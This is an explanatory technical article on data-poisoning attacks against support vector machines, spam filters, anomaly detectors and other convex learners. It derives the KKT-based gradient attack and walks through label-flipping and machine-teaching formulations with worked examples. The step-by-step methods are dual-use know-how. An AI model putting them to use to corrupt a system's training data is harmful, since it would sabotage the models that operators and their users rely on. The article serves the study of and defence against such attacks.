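# Poisoning the training data of supervised learners: support vector machines, matrix factorisation recommenders and influence functions

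## What is training-data poisoning, and what must one know to follow the attacks?

Training-data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model is "profitable to the attacker" (Mei and Zhu, 2015, *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*). The attacker does not need to break into the system or change its code. A spam filter that retrains every week on incoming mail gets some of its training data from spammers, and a malware detector that trains on samples from public repositories uses whatever malware writers leave there.

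The mathematical study of these attacks deals mostly with supervised learning, where each training example comes with an answer, such as an email labelled "spam" or "not spam", or a film with a viewer's rating. A learner is the algorithm that produces a model from these examples. For many learners, training is a well-defined minimisation problem, so one can ask how much, and in which direction, the trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. This derivative underlies the attacks on support vector machines, a type of classifier described below, and on recommender systems that use matrix factorisation (predicting ratings as products of short vectors learned for each user and each item). It also underlies influence functions, which estimate how a model changes when one training point gets slightly more weight.

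A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model is trained on, while an evasion attack, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call it in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, fools a finished model with a crafted input. A spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" evades a spam filter without changing it. Poisoning changes the filter itself, which can then misclassify messages the attacker never touched. Both attacks break the assumption of stationarity, that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution. Cross-validation and other standard accuracy checks also rely on this assumption, so a model that scores well on them can still be vulnerable to either attack.

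### Training as minimisation

Take about the smallest classifier there is. Each example has one number x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The model computes f(x) = wx and predicts the sign of the result, so that learning means choosing w. The usual recipe adds up a loss, which measures how badly the model does on each training example, and a regulariser, which penalises large parameters:

minimise over w: Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, wxᵢ) + (λ/2)w²

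The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Three losses recur in the literature on poisoning:

- Squared loss, ½(y − f(x))², is the loss of ordinary linear regression. It grows with the square of the miss, so a distant point can pull hard.
- Logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), is the loss of logistic regression. It never quite reaches zero, and every training point keeps some pull on the model.
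- Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is the loss of the support vector machine. It is exactly zero for any point that lies on the correct side with enough room to spare.

Suppose the clean data are two points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the learner uses squared loss with λ = 1. The minimum is at w = Σxy/(Σx² + λ) = 2/3, and the model classifies both points correctly. If an attacker adds one point at x = 3 with label −1, the minimum moves to w = (2 − 3)/(11 + 1) = −1/12, and the model misclassifies both clean points.

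*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) suggested regularisation as an early defence, reasoning that a penalty on complexity smooths the solution and leaves an adversary less to exploit. The paper described its section on defences as speculative. The toy example gives some reason for caution, because a larger λ pulls w towards zero, but w = −1/(11 + λ) stays negative however large λ is. The penalty limits the size of the parameters but does not identify which training points to trust.

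### The support vector machine

With several features the model becomes f(x) = w·x + b, and the boundary between the two classes is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary with the widest margin, the margin being the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. Real classes overlap, so the usual "soft-margin" version lets points violate the margin at a price:

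minimise ½w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which point i falls short of the required margin, and at the optimum it equals that point's hinge loss. The SVM therefore minimises hinge loss plus a regulariser, with C in place of 1/λ. A larger C penalises violations more heavily, so the boundary follows individual points more closely.

The problem has an equivalent form, the dual, which gives each training point a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, called its dual variable. The weights satisfy Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and the solution is w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. So C also limits the weight of any one point, honest or poisoned. The dual uses the data only through inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so replacing these with a kernel function can give curved boundaries by the same method.

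Training points fall into three kinds according to their dual variables. The names in the table come from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), the first paper to base an attack on this structure.

| Kind of point | Dual variable | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vector | 0 < α < C | exactly on the margin, y f(x) = 1 |
| Error support vector | α = C | inside the margin or on the wrong side, y f(x) < 1 |
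| Reserve point | α = 0 | beyond the margin, y f(x) > 1 |

Despite its name, an error support vector may be on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. Removing a reserve point, or moving it slightly, does not change the model.

On the two clean points of the toy data, with C = 1 and b left out, the SVM learns w = 1, and both points lie on the margin. A third clean point at x = 2 with label +1 would be a reserve point. If the attacker instead adds x = 3 with label −1 to the original pair, w falls to −1/3. The poison point lies on the new margin with α = 7/9, and the two clean points become error support vectors with α = 1, so w = 1 + 1 − 3 × 7/9 = −1/3. An attacker has to keep the poison among the support vectors, since as a reserve point it would have no effect on w.

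### Convexity, the Hessian and the KKT conditions

All three losses, with the regulariser and a linear model, give a convex training problem. A function L of the parameters θ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

L(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ tL(θ) + (1 − t)L(θ′) for every t between 0 and 1

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. When the training objective is convex, the training data therefore largely determine the model, so an attacker who knows the data can predict the outcome of training. The training objectives of matrix factorisation and neural networks are not convex.

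The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with entries

Hⱼₖ = ∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ

The Hessian H describes the curvature of the loss. A small push from a new training point moves the minimum much less where the loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat. In the one-parameter example with squared loss, the Hessian is Σx² + λ, which is 3 on the clean data and 12 after the attack. To a first approximation, the model moves by the push divided by the curvature. With many parameters, the push is instead multiplied by the inverse of H. This inverse must exist, and Mei and Zhu point out that it does for regularised logistic regression.

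Hinge loss has a kink, where no second derivative exists, and the constrained form of the SVM avoids the difficulty. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. For minimising L(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 they read

∇L(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ∇gᵢ(θ) = 0, with μᵢ ≥ 0, gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 and μᵢgᵢ(θ) = 0

These conditions mean that no small permitted step lowers the objective further, and that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier μᵢ of zero. The table of SVM points lists the conditions for one learner. For a convex problem that meets mild regularity requirements, a point is optimal exactly when it satisfies them. An attacker can therefore replace the statement "θ is what the learner produces from this data" with a list of equations and differentiate them. Mei and Zhu use this replacement to simplify the attacker's bilevel problem,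 an optimisation that has the learner's own optimisation among its constraints.

### What the attacker can choose

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, and much of their vocabulary is still used. A causative attack, such as poisoning, influences the training data, while an exploratory one probes or exploits the model without changing it. An integrity attack lets hostile input through, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Barreno and colleagues treated the third axis as a continuum from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few chosen inputs, to indiscriminate ones, meant to raise the error in general.

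*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a hypothetical example of a targeted attack that looks harmless. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks before, the spammer emails a harmless sentence made of the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words treats the two messages identically, so if it has learned to accept the first, it will accept the second. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the pitch arrives, and it would be harder with a word like "Viagra" that already counts heavily as a sign of spam.

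Later work introduced model-targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses particular parameters θ* in advance and tries to make the learner arrive at them. The distance between θ* and the parameters actually learned is a simple measure of how far the attack fell short. Such an attack can also serve either of the older aims if the attacker first finds a θ* with the faults that aim requires.

The attacker may add points, change the features of existing points, or change their labels. Adding points is often the most realistic, since outsiders can rarely edit a company's training database but can often send it new data. However, they cannot always choose the labels of the points they add. If staff label the examples by hand, they will label a poisoned email as spam when it is plainly spam. Changing labels is also mathematically difficult, because a label can only be −1 or +1, so the attacker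 cannot differentiate with respect to it. Mei and Zhu leave such discrete changes for later work.

The poisoning budget limits how much the attacker can change the training data. It may be a count, such as at most B altered examples, or a bound on the total size of the changes. Mei and Zhu also consider a softer version, in which every departure from the clean data carries a penalty that the attacker weighs against the gain.

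The last choice is how much to assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the training data. Biggio and colleagues conceded in 2012 that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but argued that an attacker could draw a surrogate data set from the same distribution, and that the white-box case gives a worst-case analysis. Mei and Zhu likewise call full knowledge of the algorithm a strong assumption and a starting point. Barreno and colleagues defend assuming a strong attacker as normal practice in computer security, where overestimating an adversary is the safer mistake. This assumption is sound for designing a defence but a poor basis for estimating how much damage real attackers will do.

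### Work before 2011

The theory is older than the attacks. In 1985 Leslie Valiant, who had founded the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning a year earlier, added malicious errors to it, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out the consequences in a study first presented in 1988. In their model each training example is, with probability β, the free choice of an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the internal state of the learner. They proved that for essentially any interesting class of rules, a learner that is to keep its error below ε can tolerate only

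β < ε/(1 + ε)

The proof takes two rules that disagree only on rare inputs, which occur with probability ε. Whichever rule is true, the adversary supplies examples of those inputs labelled by the other rule. At β = ε/(1 + ε), correct examples of those inputs appear at rate (1 − β)ε, which equals the rate β of forged ones. The data then look the same under either rule, so no amount of data or computation can reveal which is true. For 90 percent accuracy (ε = 0.1), the limit is one forged example in eleven. Random errors are far less harmful. For some classes of rules, efficient algorithms can still learn when labels are randomly flipped at any rate below one half.

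The bound holds for every learner, but it assumes a worst-case data distribution and a worst-case adversary. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attacker who controls 1 percent of the mail could do to a particular spam filter, or show how to carry out the attack. Theorists still study the malicious noise model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with a variant in which the adversary, rather than chance, picks the examples to corrupt.

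Security researchers began with detectors simple enough to analyse by hand. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues studied one that treats every point within a fixed radius of the training mean as normal and retrains on the points it accepts. To make the detector accept a point outside that radius, the attacker repeatedly adds points just inside the edge on that side, which moves the mean towards the target. If the detector starts with N clean points and never discards any data, moving the mean by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) poison points. With 1,000 clean points and a distance of three radii, that is about 19,000.

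Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, showed that this exponential requirement depends on the detector keeping all its past data. Detectors in use have to discard old data to keep up with changing traffic. If the detector holds a fixed number n of points and each new one replaces an average one, i poison points move the centre by i/n radii, so moving it the same three radii takes only 3,000 points when n = 1,000. Kloft and Laskov also found that if the attacker supplies no more than a fraction ν of the incoming data, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, about 0.05 for a 5 percent share, however long the attack goes on. This guarantee assumes that the honest traffic stays centred where it began and that the detector accepts all of it.

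A less artificial target was a network monitor based on principal component analysis. The monitor finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most and flags whatever lies far from them. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) added fluctuating junk traffic along the route of a planned denial-of-service attack, so that the monitor came to treat variation there as normal. On data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes, the monitor missed 24 percent of attacks, up from 4 percent, when the junk increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 percent. A slower version, which raised the volume by 5 percent a week for three weeks, gave the attack a 50 percent chance of evading detection. The same group presented a defence in *Antidote* (2009).

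Others attacked systems that write their own blocking rules. Barreno and colleagues describe how Newsome, Karp and Song planted meaningless features in every virus sample that a detector trained on. The detector learned to require those features, so later viruses without them went undetected. Chung and Mok got a worm-blocking system to treat their machine as infected, then sent it imitations of legitimate traffic, which the system learned to block.

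The best-known early result is an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its header, and that every attack email enters the training set labelled "spam". In the dictionary attack, the attacker fills these emails with ordinary words, which the filter then associates with spam. With 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups and control of 1 percent of the training messages, the attack made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The attack emails were long, so at 2 percent of the messages they held about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. A focused version of the attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. When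 the attacker could guess only 30 percent of the target's words, the attack still changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets, but the test covered only 20 targets and used 300 attack emails for each.

The same paper tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without a suspect email and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught every dictionary email without flagging any non-attack email. The defence failed against the focused attack because that attack affects a message that has not yet arrived.

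SpamBayes scores each word separately, so Nelson and colleagues could derive the best attack directly from its formula. The attacker includes every word that the next legitimate message might contain. In an SVM, however, moving one training point changes the dual variables of other points, and through them the whole boundary, so the attacker in the 2012 paper had to calculate that change before deciding where to place the poisoned point.

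## How can one added point raise a support vector machine's error?

The earliest attacks on support vector machines (SVMs) only changed the labels of existing training points. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, found that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. They also proposed a defence, a simple correction to the kernel matrix (the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points). A year later, the same three authors studied attacks that add points.

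### Flipping labels

The 2011 attack used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) turned the choice into an optimisation problem. Each flip uses part of the attacker's budget, and the attacker tries to make the retrained classifier's loss on a test set as large as possible. Any single flip can change the classifier, so picking flips by their effect on the current classifier does not work well. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues attempted that search to find a true optimum for comparison, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

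Their algorithm, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for a relabelled training set S′ that the original classifier f fits badly and the retrained classifier f′ fits well:

minimise over S′: g(S′, f′) − g(S′, f)

Here g is the loss on S′ plus the regulariser. ALFA includes every training point twice, once with each label, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It then alternates between training an SVM with the weights fixed and finding new weights by linear programming with the SVM fixed, usually for five to ten rounds. Finally, it flips the labels of the points whose flipped copies have the largest weights, until the budget runs out. This took about three seconds for 300 training points.

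On two artificial data sets with 100 training points each, flipping 20 chosen labels raised an SVM's error from 3.2 to 32.4 percent on one and from 5.1 to 40.8 percent on the other. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. The SVM used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which decreases as the distance between x and x′ grows.

The results on ten real data sets, with 200 training points each, were less one-sided. Random flipping had to change 37 to 47 percent of the labels to bring a linear SVM to 50 percent error, which is no better than guessing. ALFA had to change 17 to 44 percent. A cruder rule, which first flips the labels of the points furthest from the boundary, needed no more flips than ALFA on five of the ten data sets. ALFA's advantage was clearer with the RBF kernel, where it needed 2 to 22 percent against 7 to 42 percent for random flips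 and beat the other strategies on every data set. The kernel correction from 2011 gave some protection against random label errors, but Xiao and colleagues found that ALFA still did great damage to SVMs that used it.

### How the trained machine responds to a moving point

Unlike a label, the features of an added point usually vary continuously, so an attacker can improve the point by small steps. Biggio and colleagues built their 2012 attack on this, in a paper that later won ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022). Their white-box attacker adds one point xₐ with a label yₐ chosen beforehand. The class of that label is the "attacking" class and the other is the "attacked" class. The attacker also draws a validation set from the same distribution as the training data and maximises the hinge loss on it:

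L(xₐ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ))

The sum runs over the validation points, and f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the attack point. The attacker uses hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes because that number changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The validation set is separate because the attacker wants to raise the error on new data, not just on the training points.

This is a bilevel problem, of the kind that Mei and Zhu later put in general form. On a validation point xₖ the SVM's output is

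f(xₖ) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼK(xⱼ, xₖ) + b

where j runs over the training points, including the attack point. Moving xₐ changes the output directly, through the kernel value K(xₐ, xₖ). It also has an indirect effect, because retraining gives new dual variables and a new bias b. The KKT conditions supply the indirect part. Write

Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) and gᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1 = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼαⱼ + yᵢb − 1

At the optimum, gᵢ is zero for every margin support vector, and Σⱼ yⱼαⱼ = 0. Now let the attack point move so little that no training point changes from one kind to another. Error support vectors keep α = C and reserve points keep α = 0. Only the bias and the dual variables of the margin support vectors can change, and they have to change in such a way that those points stay exactly on the margin. Let u be one coordinate of xₐ, and let the subscript s collect the margin support vectors. Differentiating the conditions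 gives

Qₛₛ ∂α/∂u + yₛ ∂b/∂u = −αₐ ∂Qₛₐ/∂u

yₛᵀ ∂α/∂u = 0

There is one equation for each margin support vector and one more for the bias, which matches the number of unknowns. With v = Qₛₛ⁻¹yₛ and ζ = yₛᵀQₛₛ⁻¹yₛ, the solution is

∂b/∂u = −(αₐ/ζ) vᵀ ∂Qₛₐ/∂u

∂α/∂u = −αₐ (Qₛₛ⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) ∂Qₛₐ/∂u

This is again a push divided by a curvature. The push is αₐ ∂Qₛₐ/∂u, the inverse of Qₛₛ does the dividing, and the terms in v keep the sum of the yⱼαⱼ at zero. The slope of the validation loss follows by the chain rule:

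∂L/∂u = −Σₖ (Qₖₛ ∂α/∂u + yₖ ∂b/∂u + αₐ ∂Qₖₐ/∂u)

The sum includes only validation points with non-zero loss, which avoids the kink in the hinge loss. Biggio and colleagues printed their version of this formula without the minus sign, both in 2012 and in their 2014 chapter, so anyone who copied it literally would move the point in the direction that lowers the validation loss.

The formulas hold unchanged as long as the attack point is an error support vector, with αₐ fixed at C. If it lies on the margin, the system also includes the point's own condition, which has extra terms because moving the point changes its kernel values with all the other support vectors.

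### Building the point

The position of the attack point enters these formulas only through derivatives of the kernel, and these are short expressions:

| Kernel | K(xᵢ, xₐ) | Derivative with respect to xₐ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ·xₐ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ·xₐ + R)ᵈ | d(xᵢ·xₐ + R)ᵈ⁻¹xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xₐ‖²) | 2γK(xᵢ, xₐ)(xᵢ − xₐ) |

A kernel SVM draws a flat boundary in an implicit feature space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Earlier attacks on kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's, constructed their points in that space. An attacker cannot practically submit such a point, because training data consist of images or emails, not implicit features. Differentiating the kernel instead gives a direction in input space, such as a change to each pixel of an image.

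The search starts by copying a point from the attacked class and flipping its label. In each round, the algorithm retrains the SVM with this attack point included, computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's position, and moves the point a small fixed distance in that direction. It stops when a step raises the validation loss by less than a set threshold. Retraining takes little compute because an incremental method, which Cauwenberghs and Poggio published in 2001, updates the previous solution instead of starting afresh.

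The steps have to be small because the derivative holds only while every training point stays the same kind of point, and it is hard to tell in advance how far the attack point can move before one of them changes. The usual remedy, trying several step lengths and keeping the best, would take a lot of computation to update the SVM for every large step. The starting point also matters because every term of the gradient contains αₐ, so an attack point that becomes a reserve point has a gradient of zero and stays where it is. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise starting well inside the attacking class's margin, and a flipped copy is an easy way to get a point with a nonzero αₐ.

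With a linear kernel the algorithm also needs a limit on how far the point can move, because the derivative does not shrink towards zero with distance as it does with an RBF kernel. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface in the linear case as unbounded. Strictly, the regulariser keeps w finite wherever the point is placed, since ½w·w cannot exceed C times the number of training points (the value of the training objective at w = 0 and b = 0). The loss can still keep rising as the point moves far beyond any plausible data. The 2014 version sets a lower and an upper bound on each feature, and moves any point that leaves this box back to its edge.

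### The attack in one dimension

The toy SVM from the introduction, with no bias and C = 1, is small enough to solve for every position of the attack point. The clean points are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The attack point lies at c > 0 and has label −1. Training minimises

w²/2 + 2 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + cw)

where the middle term is the hinge loss of the two clean points together. For w between −1/c and 1 the slope of this expression is w − 2 + c. It is zero at w = 2 − c, and that is the minimum whenever 2 − c falls inside the interval. Otherwise the minimum is at one of the two kinks.

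| Attack point | w | Clean points | Attack point's kind | dw/dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < c < 1 | 1 | margin, α's add up to 1 + c | error, α = 1 | 0 |
| 1 < c < 1 + √2 | 2 − c | error, α = 1 each | error, α = 1 | −1 |
| c > 1 + √2 | −1/c | error, α = 1 each | margin, α = (2c + 1)/c² | 1/c² |

The dual variables explain the jumps in the last column. The weight w equals the sum of the clean points' α's minus cαₐ. While c is below 1, the clean points' α's rise by exactly enough to cancel the growth in cαₐ as the attack point moves out, so w does not change. At c = 1 both of these α's reach the cap C. They can no longer offset the attack point, and w falls by one unit for every unit that c rises. At c = 1 + √2, about 2.41, the attack point reaches the margin. From there the SVM fits the attack point, and the w required to do so gets smaller in magnitude as the point moves away, so w rises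 back towards zero from below.

The SVM classifies both clean points correctly while c is below 2 and misclassifies both once c passes 2, however far out the attack point goes. Their hinge loss is zero up to c = 1, rises to 2√2 (about 2.83) at c = 1 + √2, and then falls slowly towards 2. Past this peak, the loss that the attacker is tracking decreases even though the SVM still misclassifies both points.

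If the attacker uses points at ±1 for validation, a search that starts anywhere below c = 1 never moves, because the slope there is zero. A search that starts from the flipped copy of the clean point at x = 1 would also stop immediately, since that copy is on the first kink, where the validation loss is still zero. A search that starts slightly further out climbs past c = 2 towards the peak. A larger and noisier validation set would normally contain some points with non-zero loss, but the surface would still be flat wherever w is constant. With squared loss, the same three points give w = (2 − c)/(3 + c²) when λ = 1. This also changes sign at c = 2, but it has no kinks or flat stretches.

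### What the experiments found

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack in two dimensions, where they could plot the whole error surface. The two classes were Gaussian clouds centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, and each had 25 training and 500 validation points. For every position of the attack point in a square around the data, they retrained the SVM and measured its hinge loss and classification error. With a linear kernel, the search for the best attack point ended in a corner of the box that bounded it. With an RBF kernel, it found a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error in the square. The hinge loss tracked the error rate well with both kernels.

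The better-known experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A linear SVM with C = 1 was trained on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0, and the attacker had another 500 images for validation. In the runs shown, adding one attack image raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent on a test set of about 2,000 images per digit. Optimisation made the attack images look more like the digit they were labelled as. The foot of the 7 straightened until the 7 resembled a 1, and the 4 gained a ring of noise like the outline of a 0.

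These figures come from the best of five starting points, as Biggio and colleagues explained in 2014. The selection doesn't invalidate the result, because an attacker who knows the training data can repeat the search as often as desired and keep the best point. A typical run, however, raised the error less. In a second experiment, they averaged over many random training sets and did not restart the search. The attacker then had to control 4 to 6 percent of the training data to reach the same 15 to 20 percent error.

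The samples were also very small. One point is 1 percent of a 100-image training set, and a linear boundary fitted to 100 images in a space of 784 pixels has a lot of freedom to turn. Biggio and colleagues reported high variance between runs, which they attributed to the small samples. Each search began with a single random label flip and the error rose from there, so the experiments show that a well-placed point can do far more harm than a random mislabelled one. They give little indication of how much one point could affect an SVM trained on 100,000 images.

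*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) gives some idea of the damage when an attacker flips labels in a larger training set without optimising the attack. Khan and Abusaqer trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and gave random wrong labels to 5, 10 or 20 percent of them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost.

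| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

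In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, 1,600 random label flips lowered the linear SVM's accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points, while in the 2012 experiment about five optimised training points among 100 raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. The two results can't be compared directly, because Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers separated ten classes and had 80 times as much training data. Their numbers are also rough. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about one percentage point, and on Fashion-MNIST the SVM did slightly better with 20 percent of the labels flipped than with 10. The pattern agrees with Xiao and colleagues' 2012 finding that linear SVMs tolerate a good deal of random label noise. The random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy throughout, though Khan and Abusaqer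 caution against reading this as general robustness to poisoning.

### The limits of the 2012 attack

Biggio and colleagues called their procedure "crude" and listed several restrictions. The most important in practice is that the attacker must control the label of the added point. In the digit experiment, this means getting an image that began as a 7 into the training set with the label 1.

Outsiders do supply labels in some systems. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, mention collaborative spam filters, where an attacker may hold an account whose feedback trains the filter, and PDFRate, an online malware detector that could ask users to confirm its verdicts on the files they submitted. They also applied the gradient method to label flipping. Choosing the best set of flips is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every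 case efficiently, so one of their attacks lets labels take values between −1 and +1 and follows the slope of the error.

The attack is also limited by the need to turn features back into real objects. A list of pixel values is already an image, but a list of word counts or normalised scores may not correspond to any email that someone could write. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues left this inverse problem open and deferred the case of an attacker with only surrogate data to later work. As a defence, they suggested in 2014 replacing the hinge loss with a bounded loss such as the ramp loss, which stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side and so limits the effect of any one point. Training then becomes non-convex and requires more computation.

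The method optimises one point at a time. To add several, the attacker places the first, then searches for the second with the first already in the training set, and so on. This search can miss two points that do little separately but much together. Even for a single point, the search may stop at a local maximum, and the gradient does not show how much better another position would have been. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) raises the same objection to another gradient attack built on the KKT conditions, which was not certified as globally optimal. Biggio and colleagues proposed moving all the attack points at once as a next step, and noted that choosing the best set of starting points would still be hard.

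## How can an attacker steer a learner to a chosen model with the least change?

The 2012 attack raises an SVM's error without aiming for a particular boundary. An attacker may want something more specific, such as a spam filter that works normally but ignores one word. The attacker also has a reason to keep changes to the data small, because large ones attract notice. Mei and Zhu express both goals as a single optimisation problem that covers many learners.

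### Risk plus effort

Let D₀ be the clean data and D the data after the attack. The learner returns θ̂(D), the parameters that minimise its training objective L(D, θ), possibly under constraints. The attacker solves

minimise over D in 𝒟: R(θ̂(D)) + E(D, D₀), where θ̂(D) minimises L(D, θ)

The attacker's risk R is low when the learned model suits the attacker. The effort E measures how far the data have moved from D₀. The set 𝒟 contains every data set the attacker can produce.

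For SVMs and logistic regression, Mei and Zhu use a model-targeted attack with

R = ½‖w − w*‖² and E = (η/2)‖X − X₀‖²

Here w* is the weight vector the attacker wants, X is the table of all feature values in the training set, and η is the weight of the penalty for changing them. Other choices of R and E give other attacks. In the 2012 attack, for instance, the risk R is minus the validation loss, the effort E is zero, and 𝒟 contains the clean data plus one point with a fixed label.

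This is a bilevel problem, and such problems are NP-hard in general. The attacker can find a direction of improvement by computing the implicit gradient, the derivative of the trained model found from its optimality conditions. This takes one training run and the solution of one system of linear equations. The alternative is to change each number slightly and retrain. In one of Mei and Zhu's experiments, which uses 1,600 wines with 11 features each, the attacker can adjust 17,600 numbers, so a single step would take 17,600 training runs.

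### From two levels to one

Mei and Zhu's method requires the attacker's changes to be continuous, as with real-valued features or regression responses. The learner's problem must also be convex and regular, so that its KKT conditions can replace the inner minimisation. This leaves an ordinary optimisation problem with equality and inequality constraints.

For a learner without constraints, the KKT conditions only require the gradient of the training objective to be zero:

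G(D, θ) = ∇L(D, θ) = 0, with the gradient taken over θ

If the data change slightly, θ has to change in such a way that G stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to D gives

H ∂θ/∂D + ∂G/∂D = 0, and therefore ∂θ/∂D = −H⁻¹ ∂G/∂D

The matrix H is the Hessian, and ∂G/∂D is the rate at which G changes with the data when the parameters are held fixed. The squared-loss example from the introduction can be used to check the formula. With the attack point at c = 3, w is −1/12, ∂G/∂D is 1 + 2cw = 1/2 and H is 12, so the formula gives dw/dc = −1/24. Differentiating the explicit solution w = (2 − c)/(3 + c²) gives the same number.

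Constraints make the system larger but leave the method unchanged. The multipliers become extra unknowns, and the conditions μᵢgᵢ(θ) = 0 and any equality constraints become extra equations. The attacker solves the same kind of linear system and keeps the rows for θ.

The implicit function theorem justifies this when the equations are continuously differentiable and their matrix of derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible. There is then exactly one smooth solution near the current data, and the formula gives its derivative. The matrix is not invertible when a constraint holds with equality and its multiplier is also zero, because μᵢgᵢ then contributes a row of zeros. In an SVM this happens when a training point is about to change from one kind to another, as at the corners in the one-dimensional example.

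The chain rule then gives the slope of the attacker's whole objective:

∇(R + E) = (∂θ/∂D)ᵀ ∇R + ∇E

where ∇R is taken over θ and the other two gradients over D. In each round the attacker moves the data a short distance against this gradient, replaces any forbidden result with the nearest data set in 𝒟, and retrains the learner.

The attacker can avoid computing the full matrix ∂θ/∂D, which has a row for every parameter and a column for every adjustable number, by solving Hv = ∇R once for the vector v. The first term of the gradient is then −(∂G/∂D)ᵀv. The influence functions that Koh and Liang used in 2017 contain the same product of an inverse Hessian and a gradient.

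The attacker's problem can be non-convex even when the learner is convex, so the descent can stop at a local optimum. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) instead uses greedy algorithms with theoretical guarantees for one family of NP-hard attacks.

### Machine teaching

The formulation comes from machine teaching, the study of how to design training data that lead a learner to a model chosen in advance. The student was originally a person, whose learning was assumed to follow a cognitive model. For example, a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock must choose which samples to show a class. Mei and Zhu replaced the student with a learning algorithm and the teacher with an attacker.

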